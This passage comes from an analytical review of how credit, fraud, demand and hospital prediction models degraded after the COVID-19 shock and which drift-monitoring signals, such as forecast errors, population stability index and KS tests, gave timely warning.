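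The researchers retrained their models for each quarter on loans from the previous two. Their best model, which used XGBoost boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.788 on loans from the last quarter of 2019 and 0.776 on loans from the first quarter of 2020. Its AUC fell to 0.706 on loans from the second quarter and stayed near 0.70 for the next three quarters. The fall between the first and second quarters of 2020 equals 0.14 in Gini, almost the same as for Breeden's mortgages. The AUC of a logistic regression also fell, from 0.740 to 0.679.

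Lenders could not have retrained this quickly. To train a model for April 2020, the researchers used loans made up to March 2020 and their repayments over the following nine months. A lender would have had to wait until December for the last of those outcomes. Even with this later data, retraining did not prevent the fall, which supports Breeden's finding that the period was harder to predict.

The AUC fell most for short loans. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, it dropped from 0.698 to 0.607 for loans of one or two years, and from 0.809 to 0.776 for loans of four or five years. Rau and Shuaib attribute the difference to the larger monthly payments on short loans. Relative to income, payments on one-year loans were 25% higher than on five-year loans, so borrowers were less able to absorb a sudden pay cut, which lenders could not have predicted from the application form.

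But income shocks alone do not explain the timing. The model ranked loans from January to March 2020 almost as well as before, even though those loans spent most of their first nine months in the pandemic. Payment holidays may partly explain this. British lenders introduced them in March 2020, and borrowers who already had loans used them far more than those who borrowed later. If holidays prevented most of the defaults that lost income would have caused, the remaining defaults in the early loans may have been the ordinary kind that the model could predict.

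Lenders also tightened their criteria that spring. A model can easily rank applicants whose default risks range from 1% to 20%. If the lender rejects everyone above 5%, the remaining borrowers are more alike, and AUC falls even though the model estimates each borrower's risk as accurately as before. Rau and Shuaib do not separate this effect from a real change in borrowers' behaviour.

The link between credit use and default showed clear concept drift. Before the pandemic, people who had used more of their existing credit limits were more likely to default, but in the first six months of the pandemic they were not. Most other relations between predictors and default held, and total debt remained one of the most important predictors throughout.

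The study measures only how well the models rank borrowers by risk. It added artificial defaults to the training data to help the models learn from rare defaults. Ranking can still be tested after this change, but the predicted risks are too high to compare with actual default rates.

### A fintech rating that kept working

LendingClub, a large American online lender, graded its personal loans from A to G using both traditional credit data and other information about the borrower. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2023), in *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, examined more than a million of these loans still outstanding in March 2020. LendingClub had assigned all the grades before the pandemic, so they are a good example of frozen predictions.

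Between March 2020 and November 2021, loans with lower grades were still more likely to fall 60 days behind, and the grades predicted this better than FICO scores, the most widely used American credit scores. The grades' AUC was only slightly lower than in the researchers' main test, which covered the first two years of all loans from 2014 to 2019. In that test, a model with the grades had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for one with FICO scores and local economic data. The 0.68 was well below the British model's 0.78, so it had less room to fall.

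This result is more consistent with the British one than it first appears. The LendingClub borrowers all took out their loans before the shock, as did the British borrowers of early 2020, whom XGBoost also ranked well. The long test period may also have helped. Many payment pauses ended during the 21 months to November 2021, so the outcomes probably include more lasting defaults and fewer temporary interruptions than a test on 2020 alone would.

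Two features of the test make the grade look more robust. The sample excluded loans that had already defaulted or been repaid by March 2020, and the statistical model included each loan's year of origin. Loans from 2015, for example, were close to being paid off and rarely defaulted in the pandemic, so including the year raises the AUC independently of the grade.

The test also can't show whether the grades predicted the right number of defaults, because the researchers estimated each grade's risk from the pandemic outcomes. They report that 5.83% of the LendingClub loans fell at least 60 days behind, compared with 6.87% of credit cards from the same years, but the two products have different customers and repayment terms. Only LendingClub's original forecasts would show whether 5.83% was more or less than the company had expected.

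Default levels did change elsewhere. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a study of China by Bao and Huang, which found that delinquency on fintech loans tripled after the COVID-19 outbreak, while delinquency on bank loans did not change significantly.

### Mortgages made during the pandemic

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested whether economic data can make a default model more robust. His models summarize a borrower's payment history in a running average, and in some versions the unemployment rate and house prices determine how much weight old payments get. He trained them on mortgages made in 2015 and 2016 and tested them on mortgages from 2020 and 2021. He had to leave out mortgages from 2017 to 2019 because the periods over which he counted defaults on them included the start of forbearance.

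Adding the economic data raised AUC by 0.004 to 0.005 on Fannie Mae loans, but the gain on Freddie Mac loans was too small to distinguish from zero. In a similar test on the 2007–2009 crisis, the gains were 0.015 to 0.021 for Fannie Mae and 0.006 to 0.013 for Freddie Mac. Economic data seem to help most when a recession leads to recorded defaults in the usual way, and the 2020 recession did not. These figures compare one model with another on the same loans, so they do not measure how much accuracy a frozen model lost.

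Tan's default rates give some idea of calibration. Between 0.83% and 0.89% of the loans from 2015 and 2016 fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 0.68% of the loans from 2020 and 1.00% of those from 2021. A lender that kept expecting 0.86%, the midpoint of the earlier range, would have predicted about a quarter too many defaults for the 2020 loans and 14% too few for the 2021 loans. Over the two years together, these errors would have largely cancelled out. By contrast, default rates in the 2007–2009 test differed sevenfold. Forbearance also affected Tan's records, and Tan makes no assumption about whether it raised or lowered the measured rates.

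### Card delinquency after 2021

Both groups of Federal Reserve researchers warned that the rise in scores might not last. Goodman and colleagues expected the gains to reverse when forbearance and other aid ended, unless employment recovered strongly or households reduced their debts. The delinquency rate on consumer loans at American banks at first fell, from 2.46% in early 2020 to 1.69% a year later, according to Federal Reserve figures that Jagtiani and colleagues cite. But credit card delinquency began to rise in late 2021.

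Inflated scores could have contributed to this after a long delay. Suppose a borrower has a score of 645 in February 2020. She pauses her mortgage payments, uses government aid to pay off her cards, and by spring 2021 has a score of 665. A bank that requires 660 gives her a new card in June. The aid ends, her balance grows, and she misses her first payment in December. She is 90 days behind by March 2022, two years after the shift that made her score misleading.

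Lenders seem to have been cautious at first. Goodman and colleagues found that among people with the lowest scores, the share of applicants who obtained new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low, although banks eased their standards somewhat towards the end of 2020. If inflated scores did lead banks to lend too much, they probably did so mostly in 2021.

More borrowers would have missed payments even if every credit score had been accurate, because aid was ending and prices and then interest rates rose sharply. The rise in delinquency therefore does not prove that scores were inflated. One way to separate the causes would be to compare borrowers who had the same score in 2021 but different scores in 2019. If those whose scores had jumped defaulted more often, inflated scores were partly responsible. If both groups defaulted equally often, but more often than borrowers with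 that score had in the past, the economy is the better explanation.

Breeden found that mortgages made from 2022 to 2024 were riskier than their borrowers' scores implied. Inflated scores would produce this pattern, but he attributes it to the sudden rise in interest rates, which changed who applied for a mortgage, and he found a similar pattern in loans from 2006 to 2008. The timing favours his explanation, since scores were already inflated in 2020 and 2021 but the unusually risky loans start only in 2022. Inflated scores may have affected mortgages differently from cards, because millions of financially secure homeowners took out new mortgages in 2020 and 2021 to benefit from low interest rates.

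By 2022–2023, the score that Breeden built on 2016–2017 data was again ranking borrowers almost as well as one built on current data, with a Gini of 0.54 against 0.56. For mortgages at least, the remaining error was mostly in the overall level of the predictions. A lender could easily have made that error worse by recalibrating to outcomes from 2020 and early 2021. If its model had predicted a delinquency rate of 2.46% and it observed 1.69%, the obvious fix was to scale every prediction down by about 30%. On credit cards, that adjustment would have taken effect just as delinquencies began to climb.

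## How fast performance decayed

In March 2020, demand models lost their tested accuracy within days or a few weeks at most. Credit and fraud models lost much of their ability to rank cases in 2020 or 2021, but most of their published scores each cover two years, which is too long a period to show when the fall happened. The table leaves out the airline model, whose AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.50, because neither score is dated.

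| System | Measure | Before | Worst | Finest time unit | Time to loss | Time to recovery | Frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart shelf predictions | Items found, or correct predictions | 93% | 61% | A few dated values | Days to a few weeks | Not by 9 June (85%) | No, retrained |
| French electricity load | MAPE | 1.39% | 4.83% | Two days | Two days at most | Not by 7 June (3.12%) | Yes |
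| New York State load, three networks | MAPE, ten-week average | 2.8–3.2% | 4.5–5.3% | One day | Unknown; highest errors after 40–60 days | Unknown | Yes |
| British peer-to-peer loans | AUC | 0.776 | About 0.70 | One quarter | One quarter, by date of loan | Not by early 2021 | No, retrained each quarter |
| Fannie Mae mortgage score | Gini | 0.59 | 0.46 | Two years | Unknown | Mostly by 2022–2023 (0.54) | Yes |
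| French card fraud, country A | AUC | 0.900 | 0.665 | Two years | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| French card fraud, country B | AUC | 0.935 | 0.755 | Two years | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

### Dating the fall

The French electricity load model is the only one for which we know precisely how soon performance dropped. Obst and colleagues report that its RMSE on 16 and 17 March 2020 was already 2.8 times its earlier level.

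For Instacart, even the starting date is uncertain. Vanian wrote that the predictions became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March, while VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* dates a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found to the beginning of March. Neither gives the day the measure reached 61%. Time to loss was under three weeks if the shelves began to empty on 1 March and the low came on 20 March, but only days if both happened in the middle of the month.

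The VentureBeat article also makes it more likely that Instacart's measure was the found rate, not the share of correct predictions. The match isn't exact, since a fall from 93% to 61% is 32 points, or 34%. According to the article, Instacart also built a tool that let retailers cap how many of an item each customer could order. Caps leave more on the shelf for the next shopper, so they could have raised the found rate without improving the predictions. Instacart's figures are therefore weak evidence of how far the model's accuracy fell and how quickly it recovered.

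Very different histories can produce the same two-year score. Gini doesn't average exactly over time, but if it did, the mortgage score could have stayed at 0.46 throughout 2020 and 2021, or dropped to 0.07 for six months and spent the other eighteen at its old level of 0.59. Either way, the worst month was at least as bad as the average, so 0.46 is better read as an upper limit on the lowest monthly score than as an estimate of it.

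Tan found codes for forbearance and similar arrangements in 7.2% of the early payment histories of mortgages made in the first quarter of 2020, but in only about 0.5% of those for mortgages made in 2021. This suggests that the disturbance was greatest near the start. The British models, however, ranked loans about equally badly for four quarters in a row, which suggests a sustained drop in performance rather than a brief one.

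### Converting the scores

The cases use different measures, so a comparison needs some arithmetic:

- **Instacart.** The error rose from 100 − 93 = 7% to 100 − 61 = 39%, and 39 / 7 = 5.6 times.
- **French load.** The error rose 4.83 / 1.39 = 3.5 times.
- **Mortgage score.** Gini fell by 0.59 − 0.46 = 0.13, or 22% of its earlier value.
- **Fraud, country A.** An AUC of 0.900 is a Gini of 2 × 0.900 − 1 = 0.80, and 0.665 is a Gini of 0.33. The model lost 59% of its Gini.
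- **Fraud, country B.** Gini fell from 0.87 to 0.51, a loss of 41%.

Measured the same way, the British loan models lost about 25% of their Gini between the first and second quarters of 2020, and the airline model lost all of its Gini.

These ratios can't be used to rank the models, so they don't show that Instacart's did worst or that the mortgage score did best. An error can grow without limit, whereas the loss of Gini reaches 100% when a model falls to chance. Ratios of errors also depend heavily on the starting point. If the accuracy of Instacart's model had started at 97% and fallen by the same 32 points, its error would have risen from 3% to 35%, almost twelve times the starting level.

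Even for a single model, the measured decay varies widely with the metric. In country A, the fraud model that Thimonier and colleagues tested lost 26% of its AUC, 59% of its Gini and 98% of its AUPRC, all calculated from the same predictions on the same payments. The French load forecast error rose 3.5 times by MAPE but 2.7 times by RMSE, partly because the baseline period included the winter, when France uses more electricity and a 1% error amounts to more megawatts.

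Whether a system has recovered can also depend on the error measure. In the last seven weeks of the French test, the best mix of corrected forecasts had an RMSE of 745 MW, below its 1,005 MW before the lockdown, but its MAPE was 1.44%, still above the earlier 1.28%.

### The estimate

One simple rule is to treat a forecasting model's evaluation as invalid once the model's error reaches twice its tested level. By that rule, the French model's evaluation lasted at most two days into the shift. Instacart's measure would have reached that threshold at 86%, sometime between early March and the undated low. For demand models that failed, the best estimate is therefore **a few days, with a plausible range from one day to about three weeks**. Only the lower part of that range is based on a precise measurement.

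New York State fits this pattern less well. Its networks' average errors over ten weeks rose to only 1.5 to 1.7 times the tested level, so by that measure their evaluations remained valid. But the highest daily errors, above 10%, were more than three times the tested level. Errors can therefore keep growing for weeks after performance first drops.

Errors in the French and New York back-tests, including those for New York City, rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. The mortgage and British loan models lost 22–25% of their Gini coefficient. Performance fell by 41–59% in the two fraud tests, but that drop includes two years of ordinary ageing and any change introduced where the bank joined its two datasets, so it is a poor estimate of the pandemic's effect.

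### What a fixed expiry date assumes

Many organisations give a model an expiry date, such as a review every two years. This makes sense if performance declines smoothly. If a scorecard starts with a Gini of S₀, loses r per year and becomes unusable at S₁, it should last

T = (S₀ − S₁) / r years.

A scorecard that starts at 0.60, loses 0.02 a year and is unusable below 0.50 would last five years. *dashi* (2026) presents a software library for describing shifts in data. For gradual change, it recommends scheduling periodic retraining and watching the trend, because the slow decline may otherwise go unnoticed.

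In the 2020 cases with at least three scores, performance did not decline in a straight line. The French model's error rose by 3.44 points between the middle of its first test period, in early December, and the middle of its second, at the end of March. At that rate, the error would have reached about 6.1% by mid-May, but it averaged 3.12% in the period around that date. For the mortgage score, a straight line through 0.59 and 0.46 gives 0.33 for 2022–2023, but the actual figure was 0.54.

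A sudden drop followed by partial recovery describes both much better. The French model regained half of its lost performance without retraining, and the mortgage score regained about 60%. Instacart's model regained 75%, with retraining and possibly help from the order caps.

A model's age also mattered very little. Breeden found that a mortgage score built on 2018–2019 data had a Gini of 0.45 in the pandemic years, slightly worse than the 0.46 of a score two years older, so a bank that had rebuilt its score just before the shock would have gained nothing. In the journal version of the paper, Breeden argues more generally that, contrary to common belief, scores don't need frequent rebuilding to rank borrowers well.

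In the French data, the frozen model had an error of 1.39% before the lockdown, compared with 1.26% for a version that adjusted itself every day. By this rough comparison, up to six and a half months of ordinary ageing added about 0.13 percentage points of error. The first month of lockdown added 3.44 points, about 26 times as much.

### How models age in calmer times

Researchers have studied gradual ageing more systematically than sudden failure. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data, chose a random later date and calculated

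relative error = mean squared error on the later data / mean squared error at training time.

Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. The researchers deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, so this figure reflects ordinary ageing and can't be used to predict the effect of a lockdown. It also includes both mild and severe declines.

An expiry date would work badly for several of the error curves in their results. Some models stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly without any abrupt change in the data, so a sudden loss of accuracy does not prove that there was a sudden shock. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a linear model trained on the same records remained accurate. In other cases, errors rose and fell with the seasons.

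Vela and colleagues treat a model as accurate while its relative error, a ratio of mean squared errors, is below 2. Squaring the French load model's RMSE ratios gives a relative error of about 7.7 for the first two days of lockdown, 7.4 for the first month and 2.6 for the next seven weeks. By their standard, the model was inaccurate from the start of lockdown and was still inaccurate in June.

*PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) is the closest comparison for credit. It tested models of loan default, without updating them, on loans from successive months or quarters. The LendingClub and small-business loans predate the pandemic, but the dates of the third dataset, Indian motorcycle and scooter loans, are unclear. The table shows results for the model chosen for each dataset before deployment, with AUC converted to Gini.

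| Loans | Gini at the start | Gini at the end | Lowest Gini | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub personal loans | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 12 months |
| US small-business loans | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 3 years |
| Indian two-wheeler loans | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 12 months |

The first two lost 9% and 11% from start to end, compared with 22% for the mortgage score in the pandemic. But the Indian model had lost 59% of its Gini by its tenth month, the same share as the fraud model in country A. Unless an unreported shock hit those loans, ordinary change can reduce performance as much as the pandemic appears to have done. The first two and the Indian model all reached their lowest point one or two periods before the end and then partly recovered.

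The performance of one American credit score fell less in the previous recession. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), its quarterly Gini stayed above 0.7 until early 2011, dropped to about 0.69 and slowly recovered to 0.72. However, *Predicting Consumer Default* described a larger deterioration during the recession itself. The journal version of the Breeden paper cites a fall of up to 0.15 in some portfolios for loans made in 2008 and 2009. This figure is doubtful because the cited article appeared in 2009, too early to have followed many of those loans to default.

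Fraud models also decayed unevenly. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, performance fell most between the second and third of four test windows. Retraining raised the scores but did not stop the decline. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by about a quarter in both cases, from 0.27 to 0.20 without retraining and from 0.30 to 0.22 with it.

The smoothest curves come from *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), a study of image models trained to tell male from female pupils in American yearbook photographs taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate networks scored about 93% on photographs from the years they were trained on and 79% on later ones, as hairstyles and clothes changed. A much simpler network lost only half as many points, but it started at 69%. As with the Portuguese load forecasts, the models that scored best before deployment were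 not the ones whose scores fell least.

Part of this smoothness comes from averaging. Holzinger and Colletti plot accuracy against the gap between training and testing, averaged over many training years. Suppose a lender launches one model on the first of every month from January to December, and all twelve suddenly lose 12 points of accuracy the following 1 January, when they are between one and twelve months old. Only the newest model has lost accuracy by the age of one month, so the average loss at that age is one point. The average loss grows by one point with each further month of age, reaching 12 points at twelve months. A chart of these averages would show a steady decline even though every model lost accuracy on the same day.

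Even real gradual decline is hard to extrapolate. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared a news-summarizing model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and found that the gap between them kept widening. They then tried to estimate future versions of various models from how past versions had changed, but none of their methods consistently beat using the latest model. This suggests that an expiry date based on the trend in calm years is uncertain even without a shock.

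On balance, a sudden drop followed by partial recovery best describes the performance of the French load model and probably that of the mortgage score. The fraud tests have only two scores each, which is too few to show the shape of the decay.

### What could bias the estimate

The bias towards publishing failures may make the typical loss of performance look faster, as well as larger, than it was. Slow declines through 2020 may have been reported less often because they could be mistaken for the normal ageing of a model due for replacement, whereas a failure in the week of a lockdown had an obvious explanation.

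There is at least one published counterexample. *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (2026) trained a neural network on commercial property loans up to November 2019 and tested it through September 2020. Its accuracy was comparable to that before the pandemic, but a model trained up to February 2020 did markedly worse. The paper takes this as a sign of a real, unexpected shock, but such a shock should have hurt both models. The older model may have done better because its test included more calm months. Hotel loans, for example, began to fall behind in May, about five months into the older model's test but only two months into the newer one's.

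Measured decay depends as much on the starting score as on the final one. The fraud researchers measured their starting score on a random sample from the training years, which usually makes a model look better than it will be in use. In the study by Amed and colleagues, the Indian loan model had a Gini of 0.45 on such a sample and 0.31 in its first month of use, a loss of 30%. For LendingClub, the loss was only 4%. A substantial part of the fraud models' fall could therefore have been present on their first day in use.

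Back-tests also leave out the corrections that people would have made to a system in use. In April 2020 the average error of American grid operators' published forecasts was about 1.2 times its level of a year earlier, a much smaller rise than in the back-tests. The estimate of a few days describes how long a model's test score remained accurate, and is little guide to how long customers or grid operators went without a usable forecast.

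The most serious limitation is that all these cases share one shock. Statisticians describe the problem with an effective sample size. If n cases have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. With ten cases and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.1, and a thousand more cases would barely change it. The true correlation is unknown, but some of the overlap is obvious: the two fraud results come from one bank and one type of model, and several of the load studies use the same weeks in New York. More back-tests of spring 2020 would give a better account of that spring. To learn how quickly models fail after sudden shifts in general, researchers would need tests from other shocks.

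## Which monitoring signals gave warning in time

A warning comes in time if someone can still act on it to prevent part of the harm. A grocer who discovers on Monday evening that the bread forecast is too high has wasted some of Monday's bread but can correct the next order. A lender has less opportunity to limit its losses, because it commits the money when it makes the loan, even if the borrower defaults a year later. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, the shift begins in mid-March, the first evidence of trouble arrives at the end of June, and changing the lending rules takes another month. By then the lender has made about 4,500 loans using a model that no longer performs as it did in testing.

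Demand forecasters in 2020 could get a timely warning from their forecast errors. Fraud teams could see within hours that their models were flagging more payments, but needed longer to learn whether the extra flags were correct. Lenders were in the worst position because their early signals did not show whether their models still worked, and repayment data came too late for most of the loans they made that spring.

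### Measured outcomes

The most direct signal is the model's score on recent cases. When outcomes arrive quickly, very few are needed to detect a large fall. Suppose shoppers normally find 93% of ordered items and the rate drops to 61%, the same two levels as Instacart's availability measure. In a batch of 20 items, they would miss one or two before the drop and about eight after it. An alarm that goes off at five or more misses would catch the drop 94% of the time and go off falsely in about 1% of normal batches.

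This assumes the items are independent, which they aren't if all 20 come from one empty shop. A company that checked 1,000 batches a day would also get about 11 false alarms daily. With batches of 200 items, shoppers would miss about 14 before the drop and 78 after it, so an alarm set at 40 misses would almost never be wrong. Detecting small changes takes far more data. The company would need about 2,300 items to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 93% to 91% with a 1% false alarm rate.

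A bigger sample of loans doesn't let a lender see defaults any sooner. If a lender makes a loan on 1 March 2020 and the first payment is due on 1 April, the borrower can't be 90 days overdue before 30 June. Many defaults come later than that, and in 2020 forbearance hid some of them.

Lenders can get an earlier answer by testing over a shorter period. In *Validating Consumer Credit Scores in a Time of Extreme Uncertainty*, published by the credit bureau Experian on 20 May, Bander (2020) suggested a window of 6 to 12 months and advised lenders to run the same short test on pre-crisis data for comparison. But a six-month window that opened in mid-March did not close until mid-September. Bander also expected scores to keep ranking borrowers correctly, even if the default rate at each score changed. This was only partly right for Fannie Mae mortgages, where scores still ranked borrowers but their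 Gini fell by about a fifth.

### Forecast errors

A forecast error has a size and a direction, which makes it more informative than a hit or miss. Suppose a model's daily errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 1% of demand. Behaviour then changes, and the forecasts become 2% too high on average. An alarm that goes off when one day's forecast is more than 3% too high has a 50% chance of detecting the change within four days.

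Averaging the errors over four days works better because it reduces random error but leaves a constant bias unchanged. If the daily errors are independent, their four-day average has a standard deviation of 0.5%. An alarm set at 1.5% for this average is then as strict as the 3% alarm for a single day, but has an 84% chance of going off on the fourth day.

The French load model's errors almost tripled on 16 and 17 March, and its forecasts were mostly too high. A daily check of the average error would probably have raised an alarm by 18 March, with more than seven weeks of lockdown still to come. Monitoring forecast errors also causes fewer false alarms than monitoring raw demand, because the model already accounts for the weather and the day of the week.

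Tracking the direction of errors can reveal a change that tracking only their size would miss. This happened with Germany's load forecasts for April 2020, when a monitor that tracked only size would have recorded an improvement.

### The population stability index

Inputs and scores are available as soon as a customer applies, long before any outcome. Lenders usually monitor them with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of customers in each band with the share in a reference period:

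PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

Here e is the expected share, a is the actual share, and the sum runs over all bands. The table shows the calculation for a score with four bands that each held 25% of applicants when the lender built the model.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × 0.470 = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
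| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × −0.223 = 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × −0.511 = 0.051 |

The total PSI is about 0.13. Under the usual rule, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to a book by Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. This shift therefore counts as small, even though the lowest band has grown by more than half. Other practitioners use 0.2 as the threshold for a significant shift.

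These thresholds have little statistical basis because they ignore the number of applicants and the number of bands. With ten equal bands and 100 applicants, the PSI averages nearly 0.1 by chance alone and exceeds 0.17 about one time in 20. With 100,000 applicants, chance almost never produces a PSI above 0.0003. The PSI also becomes infinite if a previously empty band gains one applicant or a previously occupied band loses all of its applicants.

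The rise in American credit scores in 2020 would probably not have triggered a PSI alarm. For two bell curves of equal width, the PSI is about d², where d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a seven-point rise gives a PSI of 0.07², or about 0.005. Scores would have to rise 32 points for the PSI to reach 0.1. Low scores rose more than high ones, but this would have raised the PSI only to about 0.01.

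Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two more ways stability measures can mislead. Changes in two inputs can cancel each other out, leaving the score stable even though the customers are different. An input can also change when the customers' risk has not. For example, if a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing, a model that treats recent credit checks as a warning sign will rate everyone as riskier.

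The overlap is a simpler measure that adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the table it is 25 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 85%, so at least 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old pattern. This is easier to explain than a PSI of 0.13, but neither measure shows whether the change matters.

### Alarms on ordinary days

A formal statistical test accounts for sample size, but with enough data it detects changes too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change, even though a change this small would not matter to a lender.

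*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) reports that all its KS tests on sales models were highly significant but none was operationally meaningful. The distribution of predicted sales varied more than the models' accuracy did.

Card payments change a great deal from one day to the next. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied payments that Belgian cardholders made in shops from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a model to guess which day a payment came from. The more accurately the model guessed, the more the days differed. The 92 days fell into four groups that closely matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays.

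A monitor that compared each day with the day before would raise an alarm almost every weekend. Comparing Sundays with earlier Sundays would avoid these alarms. Differences between types of day mattered little for the fraud model, since adding the type of day as an input raised its average AUPRC only from 0.199 to 0.204.

### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Input monitoring alone can't detect concept drift, because the monitor's readings and the model's scores are both calculated from the inputs x. If P(x) stays the same, they will look the same too, however much P(y | x) has changed.

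Suppose a lender divides applicants into four equal bands with default rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. Restaurants close, and many of their workers, who used to be safe borrowers, stop paying. This raises the default rate in the safest band to 8%, the same as in the riskiest. If the same kinds of people keep applying, each band still holds 25% of applicants, so the PSI is zero despite the rise in defaults.

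*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* tested monitoring without outcome labels on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. Changing the outcomes but not the inputs had no effect on any of its measures, which was certain in advance because the measures are calculated without outcomes. Two other tests made identical changes to the inputs, but only one also changed the outcomes. A monitor that uses only inputs must give the same alarm in both, so it can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

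The LendingClub test also shows a problem with comparing everything to one fixed period. By the later years, ordinary change had already pushed the combined severity score to its maximum. A sudden shock could not have raised it further, though the individual measures in the score could still rise.

In March 2020 the inputs changed, often enormously, so a sensitive monitor would have gone off. It was harder to tell whether the model had become less accurate.

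### Hospital models that coped

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared drift alarms with model accuracy, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. The model was built to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Its average AUC stayed fairly stable through the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020, while a detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones signalled a shift after a delay.

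The stable AUC is only limited reassurance, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. The AUC was also calculated against labels that a program extracted from the radiologists' reports, and the program may have made more mistakes during the pandemic.

Part of the delay came from the need for enough images. The researchers compared samples of 500 images from different 30-day periods, but fewer patients came to hospital early in the pandemic, so the researchers had to extend the periods to reach 500. A shock that reduces the flow of data therefore takes longer to detect.

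Larger samples make the detector more sensitive but take longer to collect. In artificial tests, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a normal sample with images of men only. The detector responded once they had replaced 40% of a 4,000-image sample, but it never responded with 500 images. This hospital group produced about 131 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month. Sensitivity also depended on which patients were added. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the detector, but it took 30% for patients over 65.

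Another hospital model showed no clear change in how well it ranked patients during the pandemic. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, trained a model on admissions from 2013 to 2017 to predict which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. Its AUC was 0.778 for July 2019 to June 2020 and 0.783 for the following year, with both years' data taken from the same research database. The difference is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.03 either way.

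The first of those years already includes almost four months of the pandemic, so this is not a clean comparison of before and after. But the model also generally did better during the pandemic in a month-by-month comparison of 2019 and 2020. The researchers suggest that stricter hygiene prevented many infections inside the hospital, and that the remaining cases were easier to predict.

Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 116 differed significantly between the two years. Most of these were medicines and locations in the hospital, which had opened new COVID-19 units. An alarm based on these changes would have wrongly indicated that the model's ranking had worsened.

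The Brier score of the predicted risks, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, worsened from 0.163 to 0.186. But the predictions were already far too high. Only 0.6% of patients caught the infection in the first year, and a model that gave everyone a 0.6% risk would have had a Brier score of about 0.006.

In live use the AUC was 0.767, lower than in either test. Ötles and colleagues attribute this mainly to the live data feed, which sometimes differed from the cleaned records in the research database. When they replaced the live data on patients' past medicines with the cleaned version, the AUC for the first half of the trial rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Input monitoring is well suited to finding such faults because analysts can compare the two versions of a record without waiting for an outcome.

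Other X-ray studies also found that drift can be harmless or even helpful. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) followed a model through 18 months that included the start of the pandemic. The model got better at detecting lung opacity from May 2020, despite large changes in the data. By contrast, *CheXstray* (2022) found that its drift measure agreed with the model's measured performance. However, the researchers simulated the drift, so the agreement depends on which changes they chose.

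In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal data of two X-ray models only in ways that the final layer ignores, so the changes were harmless by design and the predictions stayed the same. A monitor of the internal data flagged all six changes, while a monitor of the models' outputs flagged none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for example by blurring them, the internal monitor went off in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

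The change in the average predicted probability, an output signal, was the best indicator of a worse Brier score, but a monitor of the internal data was the best indicator of a lower AUC, so output monitoring is not always the better choice. Neither X-ray model had met the researchers' minimum standard for accuracy, and the rankings might differ for a model that met it.

### Splitting a loss into its causes

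Once some outcomes are known, analysts can estimate how much of a model's drop in performance came from new inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The method of Cai and colleagues does this by comparing the old and new error rates on a mix of cases common to both periods.

Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants used to be employees and 20% self-employed, with error rates of 5% and 20%. After a shock the groups are equal in size, and the error rates are 8% and 30%. The overall error has risen from 8% to 19%. If p and q are a group's old and new shares, the method gives it a weight proportional to pq / (p + q). This produces a shared mix of 68% employees and 32% self-employed. The rise of 11 percentage points then splits into three parts:

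- **From the old mix to the shared mix, with the old error rates:** the error rises from 8.0% to 9.8%, or 1.8 points.
- **From the old error rates to the new ones, with the shared mix:** it rises from 9.8% to 15.0%, or 5.2 points.
- **From the shared mix to the new mix, with the new error rates:** it rises from 15.0% to 19.0%, or 4.0 points.

The change in relation therefore accounts for 5.2 points and the change in inputs for 5.8.

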